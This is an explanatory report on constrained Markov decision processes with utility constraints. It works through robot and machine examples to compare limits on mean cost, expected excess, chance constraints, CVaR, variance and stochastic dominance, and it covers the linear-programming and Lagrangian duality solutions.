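# Constrained Markov decision processes with utility constraints

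## Background: repeated decisions under a limit

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model for choosing actions over time to make one quantity as large as possible while keeping another within a limit. For example, a warehouse may need to keep running costs low while rarely running short of stock, and a communication network may need high throughput without long delays. In the standard version, the average of the limited quantity over many runs must not exceed a fixed number. *Discounted Markov decision processes with utility constraints* (Kadota, Kurano and Yasuda, 2006) studies a wider version, in which the limit applies to the average of a chosen function of the whole outcome. With a suitable function, the constraint can limit rare, very bad outcomes that a plain average hides.

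### States, actions and policies

Markov decision processes go back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. One example is a robot that delivers parcels in an office building. At each step, its *state* s consists of its position, its load and the crowd in the corridor. It chooses an *action* a, such as driving fast or driving slowly. The *transition probabilities*, the chances of each possible next state, depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to. The step also yields a *reward* r(s,a), which is higher for faster delivery, and a *cost* c(s,a), which is one unit for each collision.

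A run produces a long series of rewards, and the theory condenses it into one number by discounting. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks whatever comes later: with γ = 0.9, a collision now counts as 1 and a collision ten steps from now as about 0.35. One can read γ as an interest rate, or as the chance that the run continues for another step. The *return* G and the *total cost* C are then

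G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

C = c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + …

Discounting also keeps these sums finite. If every reward lies between 0 and M, the return lies between 0 and M/(1−γ). Both G and C are random, because the same robot following the same instructions meets different crowds on different days. In *Discounted Markov Decision Processes with General Utility Functions* (1995), Kadota, Kurano and Yasuda call G the "present value", a term from finance.

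A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each step. *Derman's book as inspiration* (Kallenberg, 2012) sets out the usual classes. A history-dependent policy may use every past state and action. For example, the robot might drive slowly for the rest of the day after two collisions. A Markov policy uses only the current state and the time. A stationary policy ignores the time as well, so the robot behaves the same way whenever it enters the same crowded corridor. A policy is randomised if it sometimes chooses the action by chance, and deterministic otherwise. If the only aim is a high expected return, and the states and actions are finite in number, some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal, so using history, time or chance brings no improvement.

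### A limit on the average

A limit changes that. The standard constrained problem is to

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ b,

where E denotes the average over runs and b is the limit. This is an *expected-cost constraint*, and a problem may have several of them, one for each kind of cost.

Under a cost limit, a randomized policy can have a higher expected return than any deterministic stationary policy that meets the limit. Suppose the robot never leaves one long corridor, which we treat as a single state. A fast step earns 3 and causes one bump, while a slow step earns 1 and causes none. With γ = 0.9, the weights of all the steps add up to 10, so always driving fast gives a return of 30 and a total cost of 10, and always driving slowly gives a return of 10 and no cost. If b = 5, the slow policy is the only deterministic stationary policy that meets the limit. But a robot that chooses its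 speed by tossing a fair coin at every step has an expected cost of exactly 5 and an expected return of 20. No policy within the limit has a higher expected return, because G = 10 + 2C in every run.

As Kallenberg notes, discounted problems with expected-cost constraints always have a stationary optimal policy if any policy satisfies the limits, but that policy may have to randomise. Feinberg and Shwartz showed in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that, with M constraints, an optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic stationary one. The corridor has one constraint and needs one extra action.

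Without constraints, a single policy can be best from every starting state. Constraints generally rule this out, because how much risk the robot can take in one corridor depends on how much of its limit it expects to use elsewhere, which depends on where it started. Constrained problems therefore come with a fixed starting state or a fixed distribution over starting states.

Another optimal policy for the corridor is much less attractive. The robot tosses the coin once, before its first step, and then drives either fast or slowly for the whole run. The expected return is still 20 and the expected cost is still 5, but in half of all runs the total cost is 10, double the limit. When the robot tosses a coin at every step, the total cost has a standard deviation of only about 1.15. The two policies are equally good in the standard problem because it considers only expected return and expected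 cost.

### A limit on an expected utility

A utility function gives each possible outcome a score, and the decision maker compares policies by their average scores. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) motivates the idea with two lotteries. One pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, and the other pays 50 for certain. Both have a mean of 50, yet most people take the sure payment.

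A concave function, one that rises ever more slowly, can represent this preference. Under the square root, for example, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.05 × √1000 ≈ 1.58, while the sure payment has a utility of √50 ≈ 7.07. The gamble's *certainty equivalent* is 2.50, the sure payment with the same utility as the gamble. The *risk premium* is the mean minus the certainty equivalent, or 47.50. *A Utility Deviation in Discounted Markov Decision Processes with General Utility* (Kadota, Kurano and Yasuda, 1996) examines the risk premium for policies in Markov decision processes. A linear utility has a risk premium of zero, and maximising its expectation is the same as maximising E[G].

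The 2006 problem puts such functions in the objective and in the limits. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it for a vector of totals. With one reward and one cost, it reads

maximise E[f(G,C)] subject to E[gᵢ(G,C)] ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, n.

Here f is the utility to maximise, and each gᵢ is a constraint function with its limit built in. Choosing f = G and a single g = C − b gives the standard problem. Choosing g = max(C − b, 0) − ε instead limits the *expected excess*, the average amount by which the total cost exceeds b, to at most ε. In the corridor with b = 5, the robot that tosses its coin once has an expected excess of 2.5, and the robot that tosses at every step has one below 0.6, so only the second robot satisfies the constraint when ε = 1.

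Kadota, Kurano and Yasuda use group decisions, rather than safety, to motivate considering several utilities at once in *Regret-optimal policies in absorbing semi-Markov decision processes with multiple constraints*, a companion paper from the same year. They describe a group whose members have different utility functions and each want the highest reward under their own. One way to reconcile these aims is to maximise one expected utility and keep the others above agreed bounds.

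Suppose two partners own the robot, one with a linear utility and one with a square-root utility, and the prize in the gamble above rises to 1,100. The first partner now prefers the gamble, since its mean is 55. The second partner's expected utility from the gamble is 1.66, so a lower bound of 5 on that expected utility rules out always taking it. Both utilities are functions of the same money, and there is no separate cost. The companion paper's model is related to the 2006 model but not identical to it. In the companion paper, the time between decisions is random, a run ends when the process reaches a given set of states, and the functions compare the reward earned with a target.

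Under a curved utility, the best next action can depend on what has already happened in the run, which the current state does not record. In the corridor, a robot that tracks its discounted bumps can drive fast for six steps, slow down, go fast again at the twelfth step and continue this way until its total cost is exactly 5. It earns the full 20 in every run without exceeding the limit, which no stationary policy can do. Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that the 2006 article studied whether an optimal history-dependent policy exists, and they argue that such policies are often too hard to learn to be practical.

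### The two lines of work behind the 2006 article

Research on constraints grew out of linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear limits. In 1960, D'Epenoux applied it to discounted Markov decision processes, and Manne and De Ghellinck applied it to those with average rewards. Kallenberg traces the study of additional constraints to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. Derman described a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, so that rewards and limits become functions of these frequencies.

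*Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, by Kurano (one of the 2006 authors) and Huang, treated the average-reward case and named the two usual methods, Lagrange multipliers and linear programming. Eitan Altman's 1999 book of the same title became the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, presents it as a theory of one controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. It covers finite models, infinite state spaces and the sensitivity of the solutions. Most of the book is about limits on expected costs.

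The other line left constraints aside and asked what to maximise in place of the mean. Howard and Matheson began it in 1972 with an exponential utility, and their paper gave risk-sensitive Markov decision processes their name. For the discounted return, with a parameter θ > 0 for the strength of risk aversion, the certainty equivalent of this utility is

−(1/θ) ln E[exp(−θG)] ≈ E[G] − (θ/2) Var(G),

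where the approximation holds for small θ. As Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out, the criterion penalises variance but is easier to handle mathematically than the variance itself.

Jaquette (1973), in *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, proposed a milder form of caution. The criterion selects the policies with the highest mean return, then those among them with the smallest second moment, which here means the smallest variance, and then compares higher moments in turn. A stationary policy is enough for this criterion but not always for the exponential utility, as Jaquette reported in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976). The optimality conditions that Kadota and colleagues derived in 1995 show why. Rewards already earned multiply every option's score by the same factor, so they don't affect the comparison. But at step t the remaining rewards carry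 the weight γᵗ, so the effective risk aversion is θγᵗ, which shrinks over time, and the robot may be right to take a risk late in the day that it should refuse in the morning.

Chung and Sobel (1987) derived an optimality equation for the exponential utility of the total discounted return in finite models. The 1995 paper extended their analysis to any continuous utility function and to countably many states, and proved that an optimal policy exists. Yasuda, Kurano and Kadota (1998) applied the approach to optimal stopping, the problem of deciding when to end a process and collect the reward. The three authors' 1995 and 1998 papers did not include a constraint.

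*Discounted Markov decision processes with utility constraints* cites both lines of research, the papers on constrained decision chains and those by Howard and Matheson, Jaquette, and Chung and Sobel. The article did not start a large literature. The MaRDI mathematics portal lists twelve works that cite it, though the count is incomplete. Twenty years after the article appeared, Moghimi and Ávila Pires wrote that theirs was the first practical method for solving the problem.

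### Three meanings of "utility"

The word "utility" has at least three uses in work on constrained decision processes, and papers seldom say which one they have in mind.

In much of the recent literature on learning algorithms, a utility is a second signal that arrives at every step. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, attach a number u(s,a) between 0 and 1 to each state and action and require its expected discounted sum to be at least b. Reversing the signs of u and b gives the expected-cost constraint above. Despite its name, a utility constraint of this kind restrains rare bad runs no better than any other limit on an average.

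Kadota and colleagues use "utility" to mean a function applied once to each run's total return, before any averaging. The rest of this report uses "utility constraint" in this sense.

Other authors apply a function to the *occupancy measure* x(s,a), the discounted expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Such a function might favour a patrol robot that divides its time evenly among the floors. Because x is an average over runs, it does not show how much the runs differ. Both coin-tossing robots in the corridor have x(fast) = x(slow) = 5, so no function of x, however curved, can distinguish them.

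Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, constrain risk by requiring a policy's rewards to compare well with a benchmark under every increasing concave utility function. They apply the utility to the reward of each single step and then average over time, so their constraints are linear in the occupancy measure and linear programming can solve the problem. The requirement sounds stricter than anything in the 2006 problem, but in the corridor it would again treat the robot that tosses its coin once and the robot that tosses at every step as equals.

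## Choosing what to limit: the average or the bad outcomes

Moghimi and Ávila Pires compare the two kinds of limit in a process with a single state. At each step the agent either stays, which earns 1, or stops, which earns 0 and ends the run. The agent should maximise its return while keeping it at most 1, so the return also serves as the total cost C, with a limit of b = 1.

Suppose the limit applies to the mean. A stationary policy that stays with probability p has expected return E = p(1 + γE), because after each stay the agent is back where it started, one step later. So E = p/(1 − γp), which equals 1 when p = 1/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy stays with probability 0.526. Its mean return is 1, but only a quarter of its runs return exactly 1. The return is 0 in 47% of runs and above 1 in 28%, including 4% where it is above 4. The expected excess is 0.474.

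A policy that remembers its total can stay once and then stop, which returns exactly 1 every time. Under the limit on the mean, this policy and the random one are equally good. If the expected excess must be zero, the random policy is no longer allowed.

The table compares the two policies under seven constraints, with b = 1, θ = 1 and α = 0.9. The dominance constraint uses a benchmark Y whose cost is always 1.

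| Constraint | Formula | What it limits | Random policy | Counting policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[C] ≤ b | average cost | 1 | 1 | cheap runs offset very bad ones |
| Expected excess | E[max(C − b, 0)] ≤ ε | average overshoot | 0.47 | 0 | many small overshoots equal one large one |
| Threshold probability | P(C > b) ≤ δ | share of runs over the limit | 0.28 | 0 | the size of a breach does not matter |
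| Exponential utility | E[exp(θC)] ≤ exp(θb) | all costs, the highest most of all | 10.7 | 2.7 | the result depends heavily on θ |
| Conditional value-at-risk | min over t of {t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/(1 − α)} ≤ b | average of the worst runs | 3.8 | 1 | needs a search over t |
| Variance | E[C²] − (E[C])² ≤ v | spread in both directions | 1.57 | 0 | unusually cheap runs count against a policy |
| Dominance | E[max(C − η, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − η, 0)] for every η | overshoot of every threshold | fails | passes | needs a suitable benchmark |

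### Four functions of the total cost

The identity function gives the ordinary limit on the mean. Low-cost runs offset high-cost ones, so under the random policy three returns of 0 can make up for a return of 4. If costs are never negative, the limit still gives weak protection, because by Markov's inequality at most one run in k can have a return of k times the limit or more. In the example, this guarantees that no more than 20% of runs reach 5, while the true share is 1.1%.

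Limiting the expected excess prevents runs below b from offsetting runs above it, because every run below b counts as zero. With a tolerance of ε = 0, the constraint becomes a hard limit on every run. With a positive ε, at most a fraction ε/k of runs can exceed b by k or more. But one run that overshoots by 100 counts the same as a hundred runs that overshoot by 1. A designer who considers the single large overshoot worse can square the excess before averaging, which also gives a utility constraint.

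A limit on the probability of passing a threshold, or *chance constraint*, is the easiest to explain to an outsider. For example, no more than 1% of runs may go over budget. To get its constraint function, take 1 for a run over the limit or 0 for any other, and subtract the allowed share δ. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) applies the constraint to the discounted total and lets the policy use a summary of the run so far, because a breach depends on the whole run. According to *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), Haskell and Jain studied a closely related problem in 2015, minimising the expected value of a cost under a chance constraint on that same cost.

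A limit on the probability of a breach does not account for the breach's size. A policy that slightly exceeds the budget in 2% of runs fails a 1% limit, while one that exceeds it a thousandfold in 0.9% of runs passes. Once a run is over budget, the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid exceeding it further. Moghimi and Ávila Pires add that a flat penalty for every breach gives a learning agent little information about how to improve, and that dynamic programming cannot optimise such a penalty function over an infinite discounted run.

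Even small models are hard to compute. Toyonaga and Nakao (2000), in *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, minimised the probability that the return falls at or below a target. Their example had three states, three actions and a discount factor of only 0.05, so nearly all of the return came from the first few periods. After eight iterations, the minimum probability was a step function of the target with 10,857 jumps. They bounded the exact answer between two such functions that differed by at most 0.003. In other models with fewer than ten states and actions, ten iterations often took about a dozen hours on the computers of the time.

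A chance constraint also relies on the model's probabilities being right, which is a strong assumption for events that are rare in the data. *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) addresses this for households that charge electric vehicles by requiring the probability of a breach to stay below the allowed level under every distribution within a chosen distance of the estimated one. The guarantee holds for the real household only if the true distribution lies within that distance. A larger distance makes the policy more cautious.

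The exponential function exp(θC) gives weight to every run, but the most to the worst runs. If E[exp(θC)] ≤ exp(θb), then the probability that C reaches b + k is at most exp(−θk), which shrinks quickly as k grows. This bound can be loose: for the random policy with θ = 1, it is 7% for the probability that C reaches 5, about six times the true value. θ is hard to choose because it depends on the unit of cost, and few designers could say whether 0.5 or 2 better describes their attitude to risk.

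The sign of the exponent also matters. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses exp(−λc) as the chance that a run survives a step of cost c, so high-cost runs tend to end early. The discount factor becomes the chance that the run would continue if the step had no cost. With λ = 1, the random policy in the one-state example survives with probability 0.60 and the counting policy with probability 0.37. A minimum survival rate of 0.5 would therefore admit the random policy, whose cost is erratic, and reject the counting policy, whose cost is steady. That is reasonable if a single breach is fatal and the rest of the run hardly matters. It is a poor choice if a long series of breaches is much worse than one, because the survival function flattens out at high costs.

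### Conditional value-at-risk and variance

The *conditional value-at-risk* at level α is the average cost of the worst 1 − α of runs. With α = 0.9, it is the average of the worst tenth. One can calculate it without sorting the runs, as the smallest value over t of

t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/(1 − α).

The best t, known as the *value-at-risk*, is the cost that marks off the worst runs, and the second term adds the average amount by which those runs exceed it. For the random policy, the best t is 2.71. The expected excess over 2.71 is 0.106, and dividing by 0.1 gives 1.06, so the conditional value-at-risk is 2.71 + 1.06 = 3.77. Papers differ in their notation, and Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, for example, use α for the share of bad runs itself.

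If the conditional value-at-risk is at most b, then at most a fraction 1 − α of runs can exceed b. This implies a chance constraint, but the conditional value-at-risk also accounts for how bad the worst runs are, which a chance constraint does not. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that it is the smallest convex risk measure that never falls below the value-at-risk. Among such measures, it therefore gives the least restrictive constraint.

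For any fixed t, the formula is the average of a function of C, so limiting it to b is a utility constraint. Conditional value-at-risk is the minimum of the formula over t, so it is at most b whenever *some* t makes the formula at most b. The policy therefore has to meet the utility constraint for only one value of t, and we optimise t along with the policy.

If two policies satisfy a utility constraint, then so does tossing a fair coin before the run to choose between them, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of theirs. A limit on conditional value-at-risk lacks this property. Suppose α = 0.5, one policy always has a cost of 1, and another has a cost of 2 in a quarter of runs and 0 otherwise. The worst half of runs averages 1 under each policy but 1.25 under the coin toss, so both policies satisfy a limit of 1 and the coin toss violates it.

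Dynamic programming has problems too. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) study a popular method that divides the permitted risk among the possible next states at each step. They trace its known failures to errors in evaluating the policy it returns, and construct a process in which no single policy is optimal for every starting level of risk.

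An upper limit on variance is not a utility constraint either. A policy that always costs 0 and a policy that always costs 10 both have zero variance, but choosing between them by a coin toss gives a variance of 25. Any set of utility constraints that allows both policies also allows the coin toss, so no such set is equivalent to an upper limit of 5 on the variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, make the same point algebraically. E[C] and E[C²] are each linear in the probabilities of the outcomes, but the variance is not, because it subtracts the square of the mean. A designer can still limit E[C] and E[C²] separately, using two utility constraints.

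A variance limit can also lead to strange behaviour. In one of Mannor and Tsitsiklis's examples, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If the variance must be zero, its best policy is to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1, even though this means giving up a reward in half of all runs. Limiting the expected excess of a cost avoids this problem because it counts only deviations in the bad direction.

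### A limit at every threshold

All of these constraints require choosing a threshold, a risk level or a curve. A *stochastic-dominance* constraint uses a benchmark instead, such as the cost distribution of a policy already in use. In the version for costs that Haskell and Jain describe, the expected excess over η must be no larger than the benchmark's for every threshold η.

Sums of functions of the form max(C − η, 0), with positive weights, can approximate any increasing curve that never becomes less steep. A policy that meets the condition at every η is therefore at least as good as the benchmark for everyone who dislikes cost and is averse to risk, whatever their exact utility function. Haskell and Jain worked this out for the costs of single steps. For the total cost, the same condition is a continuum of utility constraints, one for each η, of the kind in the 2006 article.

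Each threshold has its own Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating the constraint there. Haskell and Jain show that these multipliers together define a utility function, so solving the problem yields the curve that a designer would otherwise have to choose in advance. The designer must still choose the benchmark carefully. If its cost is always exactly 1, as in the table, the condition at η = 1 alone forces every run to cost at most 1, and the dominance constraint becomes a hard limit. By contrast, a very lenient benchmark permits nearly everything.

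*First-order* dominance is stricter. It compares the probability of exceeding each threshold, so it amounts to a continuum of chance constraints. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning language models, where the cost measures how harmful a response is and the benchmark is the model before this training. Because two cost distributions often cross, so neither dominates the other, the paper replaces the full condition with a single number. The method lines up the two distributions from lowest cost to highest, adds up the gaps wherever the new model has the lower cost, and requires the sum to reach a set level.

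The single number gives less protection because places where the new model is worse count as zero. If the new model's cost falls by 1 in the lower 90% of the distribution and rises by 5 in the top 10%, the sum is 0.9, the same as if the top 10% had not changed. Chittepu and colleagues also propose a weighted version, and with all the weight on the top 10%, this model would score zero. They show that such weights give control over a wide family of risk measures, including the mean (equal weights) and conditional value-at-risk (weights on the highest costs).

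### One step or the whole run

A risk measure can mean different things depending on what it is applied to. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) applies conditional value-at-risk and related measures to the reward of single steps. In effect, the method picks a random moment in a run, with earlier moments more likely because of discounting, and measures how bad the reward at that moment might be.

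This form is much easier to solve because, for a fixed t, the formula for conditional value-at-risk only changes the reward of each step, leaving a problem with ordinary constraints on expected sums. It also suits harms that happen in an instant, such as a robot moving too fast. Lee and colleagues point out that their version is more sensitive to a rare, very bad step far in the future, which would barely affect the discounted total.

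However, like Haskell and Jain's per-step constraint, a limit on the per-step conditional value-at-risk does not account for harm that builds up over a run, so it does not distinguish the random policy from the counting policy. When each step costs either 0 or 1, limiting that risk measure to some c below 1 is the same as requiring E[C] ≤ (1 − α)c/(1 − γ). This is a limit on the mean with a smaller budget, so it may well make an agent safer, but only in the way that any tighter budget would.

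Other options lie between the single step and the total. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz review models that reapply the risk measure at every step to the value of everything still to come. Optimal policies can then remain stationary, but two policies with the same distribution of total cost may receive different scores. *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost* (2021) considers the highest cost in a run, which suits harms that don't add up better, such as the peak temperature of a motor.

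### The case for the mean

The first advantage of limiting the mean is that it is easier to compute. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe a process in which half of all runs end immediately with a total of 0. The other runs pass through a series of states, in each of which the agent must either gain or lose a given whole number. The variance is zero only if the gains and losses cancel exactly. Deciding whether they can cancel means deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The same argument applies to the utility constraint E[C²] ≤ 0, which also holds only if the total is 0 in every run. But linear programming can handle limits on the mean efficiently, even in large models. The difference matters less when the rewards are small whole numbers, for which Mannor and Tsitsiklis provide workable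 algorithms.

A limit on the mean can also permit more reward. Suppose that a delivery earns 10 but, because of randomness in the environment, causes five bumps in one run out of ten. With a limit of one bump, the mean of 0.5 is acceptable and the robot makes the delivery. If no run may exceed the limit, the robot has to stay where it is and earns nothing. The one-state example does not show this trade-off because all of its randomness comes from the policy, and the agent can remove it by choosing a deterministic policy. Here the robot can avoid the randomness only by not making the delivery.

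In some applications, the average is also what people care about. A company with ten thousand robots pays one repair bill, and expensive days for some robots offset cheap days for others. The same is true of a network's average energy use. Injuries don't offset each other this way, because a person hurt by a robot in a corridor is no better off when other people are safe.

Finally, with a suitable cost signal, a limit on the mean can also bound the probability of a bad outcome, as a chance constraint does. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a signal that in effect counts the steps a robot spends in unsafe states. Without discounting, if the expected count is at most δ, then the probability of ever being unsafe is also at most δ, because every unsafe run contributes at least one step. With discounting, later steps count for less, so the guarantee holds only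 approximately unless the limit is tightened. Over 100 steps with γ = 0.99, for example, the limit has to shrink to about 37% of δ.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of an unsafe run to the same value, but the converse is false. If one run in a hundred goes wrong and then remains unsafe for 50 steps, the probability of an unsafe run is 1%, but the expected count is 0.5. This policy would violate a limit of 0.01 on the expected count, and policies that fail in the same way would meet that limit only if they went wrong in at most one run in 5,000. Limiting the mean is then more cautious than using a chance constraint, and yields less reward than the chance constraint would have allowed.

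The reward lost to a utility constraint depends on the task and can be small. In one simulated driving task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that limiting the expected excess instead of the mean reduced the share of runs over budget from 36% to 9%, while the average return fell by about 2%.

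## Solving expected-cost constraints by linear programming and multipliers

A limit on expected cost is easy to handle because expected return and expected cost are both linear functions of a policy's occupancy measure, so a linear program can find the best policy. Solving the program also gives how much more return a slightly looser limit would allow.

### From policies to occupancy measures

For each state s and action a, the occupancy measure is

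x(s,a) = P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …

Every time a policy takes action a in state s, it collects the reward r(s,a) and the cost c(s,a). Adding these up with their discount weights gives

E[G] = Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) and E[C] = Σ c(s,a) x(s,a),

where the sums run over all states and actions.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure. For example, a machine cannot spend time under repair without first breaking down. Each visit to a state is either the start of the run or the result of the step before, and in the second case it carries one more factor of γ than that step. This gives a *balance equation* for every state s:

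Σₐ x(s,a) = μ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′).

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, p(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′, and the last sum runs over all s′ and a′. Adding up the equations for all states shows that the occupancies sum to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

Any non-negative solution of the balance equations belongs to a stationary policy. To read off the policy, divide the occupancy of each action by the total for its state:

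π(a | s) = x(s,a) / Σ x(s,a′), with the sum over all actions a′.

If a state's total is zero, the policy never reaches that state and may take any action there.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses this formula to prove that remembering history does not help under expected-cost constraints. Let x be the occupancy measure of a policy with any amount of memory, and let π be the stationary policy formed from x. For π, the balance equations become a linear system whose only unknowns are the state totals. Because γ is below 1, the system has exactly one solution. Both policies' state totals solve it, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same expected return and expected cost. The proof does not extend to the expected excess, which is not a sum of fixed numbers multiplied by occupancies.

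Many authors multiply x by 1 − γ to make it a probability distribution. The limit b then needs the same factor. The lecture notes *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) normalise the occupancies but leave the limit unchanged. In the example below, this mistake would make the limit 1.5 instead of 0.15, and no policy could exceed it.

### A machine that can break

The linear program for one expected-cost constraint is to

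maximise Σ r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ b, the balance equation for every state, and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

In this example, a machine is either running or broken. At each step, a running machine can go fast, which earns 10 and breaks it with probability 0.5, or go slowly, which earns 6 and never breaks it. A broken machine needs one step of repair, which earns nothing and has a cost of 1. The machine starts in the running state, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the expected discounted number of repairs may be at most 1.5.

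Write x for the occupancy of "fast", y for that of "slow" and z for that of "repair". The balance equations are

x + y = 1 + 0.9 (0.5x + y + z) for the running state, and

z = 0.9 × 0.5x = 0.45x for the broken state.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = 10 − 1.45x. The expected return is then 10x + 6y = 60 + 1.3x, and the expected cost is z = 0.45x.

Running fast more often always increases the return, so x should be as large as the cost limit allows, which is 1.5/0.45 = 3.33. Then y = 5.17, and the machine should run fast with probability 3.33/(3.33 + 5.17) = 0.392 whenever it is running. The expected return is 64.33. Without the limit, the machine would always run fast, with x = 6.90, a return of 68.97 and a cost of 3.10.

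*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the optimal constrained policy uses up the whole cost limit whenever every policy that is optimal without the limit violates it. Suppose a constrained optimum had some of its limit left over. Mixing a small enough share of an unconstrained optimum's occupancy measure into its own would raise the return and keep the cost within the limit, so the policy could not have been optimal.

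The method scales well when the model can be written out in full. Linear programming solves a finite model in time polynomial in the length of its description (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). Each further limit on an expected cost adds one row to the program.

### The price of a repair

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program that bounds the value of the first. To derive it, attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the cost limit and a multiplier W(s) to each balance equation, and add the resulting terms to the objective:

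Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) + λ [b − Σ c(s,a) x(s,a)] + Σ W(s) [μ(s) + γ Σ p(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′) − Σₐ x(s,a)].

For an x that satisfies the constraints, the term with λ is at least zero and the terms with W are exactly zero, so the expression is at least the expected return. Now collect everything that multiplies a given x(s,a):

r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s,a) W(s′) − W(s).

If this coefficient were positive for some state and action, a large x(s,a) would make the expression as large as one likes, and the bound would be useless. If no coefficient is positive, the best choice is x = 0 and only the constant terms remain. The tightest bound therefore comes from the dual program, which is to

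minimise Σ μ(s) W(s) + λb

subject to W(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λc(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s,a) W(s′) for every s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the smallest W that satisfies these inequalities is the optimal value function of an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, which penalizes each unit of cost by λ instead of limiting the expected cost. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes the optimal value plus λb.

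In the machine example, the inequality for "slow" requires W(running) ≥ 60. The inequality for "repair" requires W(broken) ≥ 0.9 W(running) − λ, and with this, the one for "fast" becomes W(running) ≥ 68.97 − 3.10λ. The dual therefore minimises

max(60, 68.97 − 3.10λ) + 1.5λ.

This is 68.97 at λ = 0, 65.76 at λ = 2 and 66 at λ = 4. The minimum is 64.33, at λ = 1.3/0.45 = 2.89, and it equals the value of the original program. This equality, called *strong duality*, holds for every finite linear program that has an optimal solution. In infinite models it needs further conditions, often Slater's condition, which requires a policy that satisfies every constraint with strict inequality. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* gives conditions under which the two programs have equal values when costs are undiscounted.

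*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the optimal λ with the *shadow price* of the constraint, which also appears in problems of allocating scarce resources. Raising the machine's limit from 1.5 to 1.6 would increase the expected return by about 0.289. An owner who could buy extra repair capacity for less than 2.89 per discounted repair would therefore gain by buying it until the limit reaches 3.10. Above that limit, the machine already runs fast all the time and the shadow price is zero.

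### Why the right price is not enough

Moghimi and Ávila Pires point out that, for any fixed λ, standard methods can solve the unconstrained problem formed by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. But the solution may not solve the constrained problem, even if λ is optimal.

With multiplier λ, the machine's objective is 60 + 1.3x − 0.45λx, up to a constant. If λ is below 2.89, each unit of fast running adds more to the objective than its repairs subtract, so the best policy is to always go fast, at a cost of 3.10. If λ is above 2.89, the best policy is to always go slowly, at a cost of 0. If an engineer raises λ when the cost is too high and lowers it when the cost is too low, the cost jumps between 3.10 and 0 without passing through 1.5. The same jump occurs when an algorithm adjusts λ from data during training.

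At λ = 2.89, the two actions tie, so every policy is optimal for the unconstrained problem, including the one that goes fast with probability 0.392 and both deterministic stationary policies. Standard methods for unconstrained problems usually return a deterministic policy, but neither deterministic stationary policy solves the constrained problem here.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares choosing the policy and λ to playing rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses each move with probability one third, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. Only the uniform strategy protects her from such a response. Similarly, the machine's optimal policy is the one that leaves no reason to change λ. If the machine always went fast, its cost would exceed the limit and λ would have to rise. The optimal policy and the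 optimal λ form a *saddle point*, at which neither can be improved while the other stays fixed.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a patrol task with the same difficulty. An agent moves between a base and two regions, and must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. A policy that tosses a fair coin at every step spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

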